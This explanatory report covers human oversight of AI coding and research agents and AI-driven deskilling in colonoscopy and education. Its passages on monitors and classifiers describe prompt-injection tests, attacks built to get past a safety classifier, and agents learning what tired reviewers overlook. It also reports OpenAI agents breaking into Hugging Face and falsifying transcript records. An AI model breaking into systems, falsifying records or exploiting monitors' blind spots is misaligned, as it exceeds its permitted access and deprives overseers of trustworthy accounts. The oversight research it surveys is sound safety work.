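| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows that human review added very little to the classifier's protection. Testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If each command had needed approval from both, the total stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. These testers were asked about every command, and a person who saw only a handful of requests a day might do better.

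People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 percent early on to about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is a good explanation for the decline, but it doesn't explain why people approved about five in six dangerous commands while they were still fresh. Some may have trusted the agent, and some may not have understood the command. Others had little reason to care because they were working in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. A programmer whose own customer database was at risk would presumably check more carefully.

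Anthropic commissioned this study and sells the product that performed better. The study also compared that product with people clicking through requests, which is a low standard. Anthropic itself wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Careful review takes a lot of time, however. Anthropic says there are dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Two hundred requests at half a minute each take an hour and forty minutes. If a programmer ran four agents and each made that many requests, approvals would take six hours and forty minutes a day.

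Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Another AI model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky, which would raise the manual figure regardless of how well the actions were checked.

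Outside firms also tested the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, built artificial attacks to get past it, and Anthropic used some of them to reduce the classifier's miss rate on the whole set from 12 percent to 7. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack Claude agents with instructions hidden in web pages and other material, and none succeeded in auto mode. But the success rate against Claude models with the permission checks off was only 0.09 percent, so that result is mostly due to the models rather than the classifier.

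### Fewer and larger decisions

Claude Code sometimes presents a plan for the user's approval before it starts work. In Anthropic's data, users rejected 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single command. People seem to oversee a few large choices much better than many small ones. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns what they want, which they know better than anyone.

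The figure does not measure how many errors users caught, because a user may reject a plan either because it is dangerous or because they have changed their mind about a design detail. Anthropic also did not report how many bad plans users approved. An agent can still take a bad step while following a good plan. The agent that tried to delete the wrong job was carrying out a sensible request. So there is a case for leaving the tedious inspection of commands to software while people approve the plan and examine the finished change.

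Some engineers already divide the work roughly like this. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed three presumably satisfied Anthropic customers for *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, goes back to checking each step by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own code, but when Claude reviews a colleague's work, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people.

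In each of these exceptions, a mistake would be hard to undo or would affect somebody else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on how to hand tasks to AI, likewise recommends stricter limits on authority for irreversible tasks.

One programmer can easily take the decision back by changing modes with a keystroke, but this gets harder once the work has grown around automatic approval. Vorwerck reports that, across all use of Claude Code, the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Business customers who use auto mode also submit about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes that somebody should review before they join the shared code. Zhou keeps three or four sessions going at once and once started an agent at ten in the evening that had three pull requests ready by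 morning. Nobody could approve each command in that much work, which makes this a mild and mostly voluntary case of the volume mechanism. The classifier reduced the number of commands people had to approve, but the extra output gave them more code to review, and they now give some of that review to Claude.

### How overseeing agents can wear people down

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) goes beyond approval fatigue and argues that overseeing an agent damages the abilities needed to oversee it.

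Mitchell and colleagues point out that the same user wants the job finished and has to judge whether the next step is safe. Judging that properly means following the agent's reasoning, plans, tools and results, which appear faster than anyone can read. When the agent rarely needs correcting, the user follows less and less of this, and so knows least about the situation when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, and Patriot crews experienced a version of it. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who hand over the underlying work lose some of their skill at it. Users also take shortcuts. In one study the paper cites, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests.

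The most original part of the paper is its account of how training could weaken human review. AI companies train models partly on human feedback, so a person's approval can become a signal that the model did well. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because it sounds fluent, when an alert one would have read it and refused. If training counts that approval as success, it rewards whatever wins over tired reviewers, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make the next reviewer less likely to look closely, so approvals become even less reliable. This can happen without any developer intending it. An agent could also learn which failures people tend not to inspect.

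Mitchell and colleagues rightly present this as a potential loop. Other research supports parts of it, such as the finding that users prefer models that flatter them. But the paper does not follow any agent through the whole loop, and the danger depends on how much companies train on routine approvals. Auto mode removes one link, since the classifier never receives the agent's confident summary. The general problem remains, because agents trained to get past the classifier as often as possible would learn its blind spots instead of the user's.

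Anthropic's experiment supports the paper's claim about attention but not its claim about lasting harm. The fall from 17 percent to 5 percent happened within a session and may disappear after a break. Determining whether months of supervision make someone permanently worse requires evidence about lasting loss of skill, and that evidence is stronger in medicine than in programming.

The paper suggests that reviewers write down an opinion before seeing the agent's recommendation, and that the agent finish a whole unit of work and present the changes together instead of asking about each one. Employers can schedule breaks, have people regularly do the task without AI, and make sure that reviewers don't profit from approving. They can also plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, as happened to Anthropic's testers without their knowledge. A reviewer who misses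 a planted error needs rest or more training. Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a kind of workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to improve their score. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them rely on AI less, so a company that adopted these measures could lose customers to one that didn't.

Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They argue that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise while the work is under way. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. This doubt seems right for individual commands, where Anthropic's figures show no sign of adaptation. The rejected plans suggest that people cope better when asked something they can judge.

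### How much of AI research AI now does

The companies that build these agents are among their heaviest users, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, gives the most detailed figures for research. By mid-August, the company's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day worked by a member of its research staff. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time staff worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, describes the August figure as three days of research output, but OpenAI measured running time, and an agent can run for a long time without producing anything useful.

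The typical researcher used over $600 worth of AI a day, and one in ten used more than $7,000 worth. People now ask an agent for help with broken experiments, so teams that held office hours to help colleagues with them had fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them.

OpenAI says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. Its figures broadly support that. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, so the evidence about how much people contribute comes partly from AI.

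*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November, agents were completing 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They still failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running models efficiently. They did best at monitoring the training of new models, a form of oversight that is natural to delegate because it is dull.

In the study of organisations, a span of control is the number of workers one manager can manage effectively. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI, asking how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without excessive fatigue. They give no number, because it depends on the task and on how serious an error would be. OpenAI's average of three agent-workdays may be harder to oversee than it sounds, because an agent works faster than an employee and can start other agents. OpenAI reports that more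 of its researchers now run four or more agents at once.

### What the monitors read

Agents do too much for anyone to read it all. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* that AI monitors, often built from a company's own models, are now the main form of oversight for agents inside AI companies.

Monitors can look at an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs. They can also read its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they act, or measure its activations, the numbers inside the model while it computes. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code uses only the actions and the user's messages, while OpenAI combines several sources. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers that come before the human response, in this order: probes that measure activations, an AI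 reviewer, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. People therefore mainly read what software has selected for them, and the quality of their judgement depends on that selection.

OpenAI expanded this monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's report on the break-in as saying that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day earlier. That is plausible, but it is easier to design an alarm for an incident that has already happened. Henry also cites outside investigators who found successful falsifications, all of them small, in about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts they evaluated. A monitor or person reading those transcripts would have seen a record that the agents had altered.

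Written reasoning is the most convenient material for monitoring because it is in plain language, but it is becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute warned in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring methods are poorly understood and that some of the most useful methods could become less effective.

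This makes activations more attractive, because a model that leaves something out of its written reasoning still has to compute it. Lindsey's team at Anthropic used to seek a complete account of how a model works, but that proved difficult. In December 2026 the team announced that it now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within about 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on them. But Lindsey does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. A translation can read well and still be wrong, and there is little to check it against without a full account of the model's workings, so for now the tools are most useful as a second source of evidence.

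A monitor built from the same model as the agent may overlook the same things, which would make it a much less useful check. This is why monika_j and Hobbhahn want companies to show that their monitors cover every place where agents work, would detect an agent acting on its own, and are themselves trustworthy.

### Supervising a model stronger than the supervisor

Researchers who work on scalable oversight argue for using AI to help people supervise AI. Checking is often easier than doing. A person who could never have found a flaw in a million lines of code can usually confirm it once an AI points to the line. Two models can also argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, so that exposing the other's mistakes helps a model win. People could also use a model they trust to supervise a somewhat stronger one, then use that one to supervise the next. If each step is small enough,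 this might extend human control well beyond what people can check themselves.

AI already does some of this safety work better than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to fix ten known faults in other models, including deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour and tried to improve its scores. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours each. The best AI methods beat theirs, and also worked on larger models and on tests the agents had not trained for. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help.

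Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because they all came with public tests that measure whether a fix works. They cite a warning by other researchers that an automated researcher can be dangerous where flawed human judgement would let its errors pass. The monitors are there mostly to catch faults that have no such test, because nobody has noticed them yet or learned how to measure them.

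In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to measure how quickly supervision fails as the gap in ability between an AI and its supervisor grows. They treated supervision as a game between a weaker supervisor and a stronger opponent, and rated both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the supervisor's rating is *d* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)). The supervisor therefore wins half the time against an equal opponent, about 24 percent of the time at a gap of 200 points, and about 9 percent at 400 points.

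A model's general ability does not translate directly into skill at supervising or at escaping supervision, so one study estimated that relation separately for four games. It then calculated how often a chain of supervisors would succeed against a model 400 points above the starting point in general ability. The success rate was 51.7 percent for a debate, 13.5 percent for the party game Mafia (in which some players hide their identity), 10.0 percent for finding a backdoor in code, and 9.4 percent for a war game. The rates were lower against even stronger models.

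The models in that study are old now, so the exact percentages should not be applied to current ones. The difference between the games matters more. The supervisor did far better when the game was an open argument about an answer than when it was a search for something hidden, and companies have to worry about hidden flaws when AI writes their code.

Even a monitor with a low chance of detecting each harmful step can catch an agent that needs to take many of them. If the chance is 10 percent per step, an agent that must take twenty harmful steps has only about a 12 percent chance of avoiding detection. But this assumes that the chances are independent, and a monitor that misses a trick once will probably miss it again. Repeated chances of detection also don't help against an agent that needs to get only one backdoor past the monitor.

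### Outside examiners and the pace of development

The companies mostly build and test their own monitors, so outsiders need some way to check them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company, including METR and Apollo Research. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

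Six people cannot read everything thousands of agents do, but they don't need to, because they can stage misbehaviour to see whether the monitors catch it, or look for places where no monitor is running. Hobbhahn proposes something similar, though he has an interest in the idea because Apollo carries out such evaluations. The comparison with banks overstates the evaluators' power, since a bank examiner has legal authority and they are there only because the companies invited them. They can report that a monitor doesn't work, but they cannot order anyone to stop using the agents it watches.

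OpenAI has shown that a company can stop some of this by itself. After the Hugging Face break-in, it paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that a larger training run was still on hold and that much computing power had moved to alignment research and new monitoring systems. In August, OpenAI put further security restrictions on Astra. The computing power used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed, so the total hardly changed and research as a whole continued at nearly the same rate. OpenAI concluded that restricted computing power will naturally flow into other uses.

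Many people inside these companies say that no company can achieve a longer slowdown alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to continue at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He promised that OpenAI would hold back on its own where necessary but called for broader measures, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *An Alien Mind*. In the same essay, he gives the urgent need for automated alignment research as a reason for choosing which abilities to develop first, so his response to the danger of more capable AI includes developing more capable AI for that research.

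AI companies have no equivalent of a stock exchange, which can make every firm pause at once. In the same week, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out a national pause because "the Chinese won't pause." Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was sceptical of the companies for a different reason, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, which would have bound its American rivals too.

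## Loss of skill: colonoscopy with AI, and mathematical models of reliance

A programmer can easily switch off an AI agent, but can take over its work only if he still knows how to do it. Deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice, would last longer than approval fatigue, which a night's sleep may cure. It also drives the skill mechanism, in which people who leave a task to AI become less able to do or judge it and so leave more of it to AI. The most direct evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies, and it is mixed.

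### The operator kept for emergencies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this loss of skill in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But skill at controlling a plant by hand fades without use. Operators who have only watched for years may handle the controls like beginners, overcorrecting and then waiting to see what happens. They also have to take over at a bad time, because a plant that needs manual control usually has something wrong with it.

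Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. An operator who suddenly has to take over also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. The people who monitored automated plants in her day had once run them by hand, but their successors would never have done so. Mitchell and colleagues similarly worry that someone who learns a job with an AI agent's help may never acquire the knowledge needed to correct the agent.

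Her remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or to give them a simulator if that was impossible. The most reliable systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She knew of one plant where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, presumably out of boredom, which also gave them the practice she recommended.

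### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the inside of the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients are better protected against cancer when their doctor has a higher rate. AI can analyse the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the screen while the doctor works.

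Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how well doctors worked without AI once they had started using it. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system then came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, when the doctors were still getting used to the system. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

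Before they began using AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. This is a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, then for every thousand patients examined, the doctors missed adenomas in about 60 in whom they would previously have found one.

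On days with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 percent. This was about 3 points higher than on days without it, but still below the 28.4 percent that the doctors had managed before they had any AI, though that shortfall could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues point out that this could affect the wider evidence for AI. Twenty randomised trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 points on average. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, some of that gain may come from a decline in the comparison group.

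There are other possible explanations for the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as would be expected if those clinics had been partly lucky in the first period. Much of the fall also came from a few people. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell only from 25.2 to 22.4. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

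Even if AI did cause the fall, lack of practice is a weak explanation for it. In the second period the doctors still did 47 percent of their examinations without AI, and these 648 examinations were not many fewer than the 795 in the first period. A doctor with 27 years of experience is unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. A change of habit seems more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused and less motivated when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on. Doctors who have learned to wait for the AI's marker may keep waiting for it when the AI is off.

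van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the journal under the same title, preferred to call the change "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots growths, they argued, doctors can give more attention to exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. This is possible, but the Polish study measured neither of those things. The letter's practical advice does not depend on the theory. Hospitals should record detection with and without AI as separate figures and schedule regular periods with the AI switched off. In their reply, Budzyń and two of his co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials.

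Detection with AI in these four clinics was no better than it had been before, so AI apparently added no more than the doctors had lost. If it had added more, "who cares if more cancer is identified" would be a good answer, which is how one expert, commenting for the Science Media Centre, summed up a common response.

### Later studies of the same doctors' work

The review *Augmentation or erosion* searched for direct evidence that AI weakens doctors' skills and found only the Polish study. A later study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. It counted examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth of any kind) of 5 millimetres or more.

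| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it but made no measurable difference to the experienced ones. Neither group performed significantly worse after losing it than before getting it. Of the six experienced doctors, three did worse and three did better, which might be due to chance alone.

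The result is reassuring, but the statistical uncertainty still allows a modest fall for the experienced doctors, from 28 to about 23 percent. Those doctors had gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The measure also excludes the smallest polyps, which a less attentive doctor would presumably miss first.

Pedersen and colleagues stress that the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had given it up altogether. A loss that appears during a period of AI use and disappears afterwards would explain both results, and it would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. It would also mean a hospital could restore its doctors' old performance by taking the AI away. Following the same doctors through both situations would settle the matter, but nobody has done so yet.

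A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas kept improving, though they might have improved over that time anyway. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) points out that, in the same data, doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancer more than twice as often as doctors working with it. It suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in some way that the researchers did not record. But if the suggestion is right, a rising detection rate could hide worse care.

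Evidence about beginners is more limited. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality than those who had trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one or two talented ones could account for the difference.

### Students and pilots

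An experiment in schools gives better support to Bainbridge's worry about people who never learn a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 for mathematics practice. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) reports that students with an ordinary chat interface did better than a control group while they had the AI and worse once they lost it. They scored 17 percent lower on exams without AI, according to *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026). A second version of the same model, which gave hints based on teachers' advice instead of giving answers, largely removed the harm.

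The control group makes this stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study. But the experiment lasted only four 90-minute sessions, and the students failed to learn something rather than lost something they knew. The second version also suggests that the harm comes from skipping the work, since a student who gets a hint still has to solve the problem.

Airline pilots are the usual example of experts who have relied on automation for years. Park and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and Schooler in which 38 percent of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, meaning that they lost track of what the aircraft was doing. Their skill at handling the controls had held up well. If so, the pilots had lost skill in the thinking part of the job, which automation had taken over almost completely. That would weaken oversight, because a supervisor needs this skill more than manual skill.

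### A model with two outcomes

None of these studies followed the whole loop, in which a loss of skill leads people to rely on AI more, which costs them more skill. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, worked out mathematically what such a loop would do. They imagine a learner who faces many similar tasks and hands some of them to AI. The learner's skill, *θ*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect work. Delegation, *p*, is the share of tasks that go to the AI. Two equations describe how fast each of them changes:

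d*θ*/d*t* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

d*p*/d*t* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *θ*ₐ)²]

In the first equation, the term (1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) represents learning, which grows with the share of tasks the learner does alone and with how much is left to learn. The term Δ*pθ* represents forgetting, which grows with the share of tasks delegated and with how much skill there is to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting relative to learning. Skill rises when the learning term is larger than the forgetting term.

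In the second equation, delegation rises while the AI's error, (1 − *θ*ₐ)², is smaller than the learner's, (1 − *θ*)², and falls when it is larger. Here *θ*ₐ is the AI's skill, and *κ* sets how fast delegation changes. The factors in front of the brackets keep the learner's skill and delegation between 0 and 1 by slowing their change near those limits.

If the learner fixed *p* in advance, skill would settle at the same level wherever it started. For example, if the learner always gave the AI 30 percent of the tasks and the forgetting strength were 2, skill would settle at 0.54. When delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. Either the learner reaches full skill and stops delegating, or skill falls to zero and the AI does everything.

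Huang and Vishnoi prove that a single curve separates the starting points that lead a learner to full skill from those that lead to dependence. The curve passes through a tipping point where both brackets are zero. At that point, the learner is exactly as good as the AI, learning and forgetting cancel out, and the delegation is (1 − *θ*ₐ) / (1 − *θ*ₐ + Δ*θ*ₐ).

For an AI with skill 0.5, a forgetting strength of 2 and a speed of 3, the tipping point is at skill 0.5 and delegation one third. Consider a learner who starts with skill 0.4 and delegates 30 percent of the tasks. The first bracket is 0.7 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.18, so skill rises. The second is 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11, so delegation rises too. By the time skill reaches about 0.43, delegation has reached about 40 percent, and forgetting overtakes learning. Skill then falls, the AI looks increasingly better by comparison, and the learner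 becomes fully dependent on it. At skill 0.4 the dividing curve lies at a delegation of about 24 percent, so a learner who had started at 20 percent would have overtaken the AI and stopped using it.

The decline in skill would be hard to notice from the results, because the learner's work improves. His average error at the start is 0.33 with the AI's help and 0.36 without it. By the end, his error with the AI has fallen to 0.25, the same as the AI's own. Without any AI, the same learner would have been doing better than the assisted one by the time his skill reached about 0.44, and would eventually have made no errors. But nobody can observe how he would have done without the AI, and his loss of skill shows only when the AI is unavailable.

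### Why better AI makes dependence more likely

A better AI makes a smaller error, so the second bracket is larger at every level of the learner's skill. Delegation then rises faster, and the learner needs more skill before it starts to fall. More delegation means less practice, which lowers skill and raises delegation again. So at every moment, a learner with the better AI delegates at least as much, and is no more skilled, than the same learner would be with the worse one. Anyone who would end up dependent on the worse AI also ends up dependent on the better one, as do some learners who would not have become dependent on the worse one.

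With the same forgetting strength and speed as before, a small improvement in the AI is enough to change the outcome for a learner who starts at skill 0.4:

| AI skill | Delegation at the start | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | Skill rises to 1 and delegation ends |
| 0.5 | 30% | Skill rises to about 0.43, then falls to zero |
| 0.6 | 20% | Skill rises to about 0.47, then falls to zero |

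If the AI's skill is 0.8, the tipping point is at a skill of 0.8 and a delegation of only 11 percent. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that for any learner who delegates at all, some level of AI skill short of perfection leads to dependence.

The equations also show how to prevent this. Adding a penalty to each delegated task, through extra effort or a workplace rule, has the same effect in the second equation as making the AI less skilled. A penalty of 0.09 makes an AI with skill 0.6 exactly as attractive to use as one with skill 0.5, which would prevent the loss for the learner in the last row of the table. Early practice also helps, because the dividing curve rises with skill, so a more skilled learner can delegate more without crossing it.

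Huang and Vishnoi do not claim that their model measures real people. The same two outcomes kept appearing in the many variations they tried, including ones where the AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, and ones where learners pick up something from reading the AI's answers. For several variations, the evidence is simulation rather than proof. They also explain how to test the model by occasionally giving people tasks without AI and tracking how much they delegate, but they have tried this method only on made-up data.

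The model's most important assumption is that a learner who practises enough becomes perfect and so overtakes any imperfect AI. In many fields, people stop improving well short of perfection. If the best a person can do is still worse than the AI, the second bracket never turns negative, delegation never falls, and the model no longer has an outcome with full skill. Everybody ends up dependent unless something other than performance keeps them practising. Since AI already outperforms experts at a growing number of tasks, this version may be more realistic for much professional work. But in this version, people who depend on the AI also do better work than those who don't, as long as the AI is available and someone can tell when it is wrong.

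### A threshold at 0.85

Park and colleagues built a similar model and drew much bolder conclusions. Their learner also gains skill through practice, loses it through delegation, and delegates more when the AI is better. They add social pressure, which makes people delegate more when others do, and a small ability to relearn skills that are almost gone. They simulated 100 people over 200 steps at different levels of AI ability, where 1 is the level of a human expert.

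When AI ability was below 0.80, the simulated people kept more than 80 percent of full skill. At 0.85 they kept 59 percent, at 0.90 they kept 16 percent, and at 0.95 less than 5 percent. Park and colleagues call the steepest part of this drop, at about 0.85, a critical threshold. By their measure, an average of scores on four professional and academic tests, GPT-4 had crossed the threshold by March 2023.

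The exact figure of 0.85 is not very reliable, since it moved between 0.82 and 0.92 as Park and colleagues changed their assumptions. Their equations alone have no threshold there, and people who keep their skills can remain independent at any AI ability below 1. The drop at 0.85 appears because the simulation adds random variation, which pushes some people over the dividing line, so its position depends on how much randomness the researchers put in. A test score is also a poor measure of how well an AI does a whole job, and Park and colleagues accept that their figures for real models are upper bounds.

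Park and colleagues tested the model against the studies of colonoscopy, students and pilots, and a fourth on satellite navigation. In each case they took the one reported decline and calculated the rate of forgetting that would produce it. For the Polish doctors, a fall of 21 percent in 12 weeks gives a rate of about 2 percent a week. This calculation cannot fail, because some rate will fit any decline. They concede that such fits have "zero degrees of freedom". The formula also leaves out practice, although the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations unaided. For the pilots, it wrongly equates 38 percent of people failing a test with everyone losing 38 percent of their skill.

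Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. With three adjustable numbers, the model closely tracks 102 results from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. It also beats simpler curves with 16 or 30 adjustable numbers on a standard measure that penalises extra ones. The fit is impressive, but the data have little to do with AI. Park and colleagues used internet access as a stand-in for delegation, and the series ends before most pupils had a chatbot. Across the wealthy countries of the OECD, the average score fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points were lost between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools.

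The fit also used only the equation for skill. It took delegation from the internet figures, so it did not test the model's assumption that a loss of skill leads to more delegation. The loop and the threshold both depend on that assumption. Park and colleagues say that the threshold is a hypothesis that follows from the model and that nobody has observed it.

### What 20 percent practice would achieve

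Park and colleagues recommend that people do a fifth of their tasks without AI, for instance on one day a week. In their simulation, with an AI ability of 0.90, this raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92 percent more capability, but they also say it preserves "the majority of human capability", which is wrong because people with a skill of 0.305 have lost more than two thirds of their original skill. The simulated people stayed above one half, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient, only when they did 40 percent of their tasks without AI.

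Huang and Vishnoi's equations give an even less hopeful result. If a rule holds delegation at 80 percent and the forgetting strength is 2, skill settles at 0.11. That forgetting strength is only illustrative, and at 0.25 the same rule would keep skill at one half. The right amount of practice therefore depends on how fast a skill fades, which nobody has measured well for most skills. The Polish clinics are a reason not to pick a number in advance, since their doctors worked without AI more than twice as often as Park and colleagues recommend and their unaided detection rate still fell.

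In the model, a lost skill is also almost impossible to recover. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to regain it. This result follows from the assumption that people learn slowly when they know little, and it leaves out books, teachers and people elsewhere who kept the skill. The Norwegian doctors, who had used AI for months, performed about as well without it as they had before. Their case was too mild to test full dependence, but it doesn't support the idea that people become trapped in it.

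### Which skills are worth keeping

In both models, any loss of skill counts as harmful. Yet few people miss being able to extract square roots by hand, and keeping up that skill takes time from other things. Park and colleagues tested this objection by giving their simulated people a second skill. When AI could do only the first, people who put the freed time into the second ended up slightly more capable overall. When AI could do both, both skills collapsed. But the model includes only two skills, and real work with AI also creates new ones. Heydari notes that people who delegate a task may get less practice at doing it while getting better at supervising it.

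How well people can oversee an AI without being able to do the task themselves depends on the task. A doctor needs much the same skill to judge whether the AI has marked a real adenoma as to find one unaided, and exactly the same skill to notice one the AI has missed. In such tasks, people who give up the skill also give up oversight. The skill matters less when people can check the answer another way, such as by having a second program repeat a calculation.

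Heydari also points out that an institution can misjudge the benefits of AI. Suppose people's performance with AI falls from 90 to 85, and without it from 80 to 70. The advantage of using AI has grown from 10 points to 15, even though people do worse both with and without it. An institution that judges its AI only by comparing days with and without it would mistake this for success and rely on the AI more.

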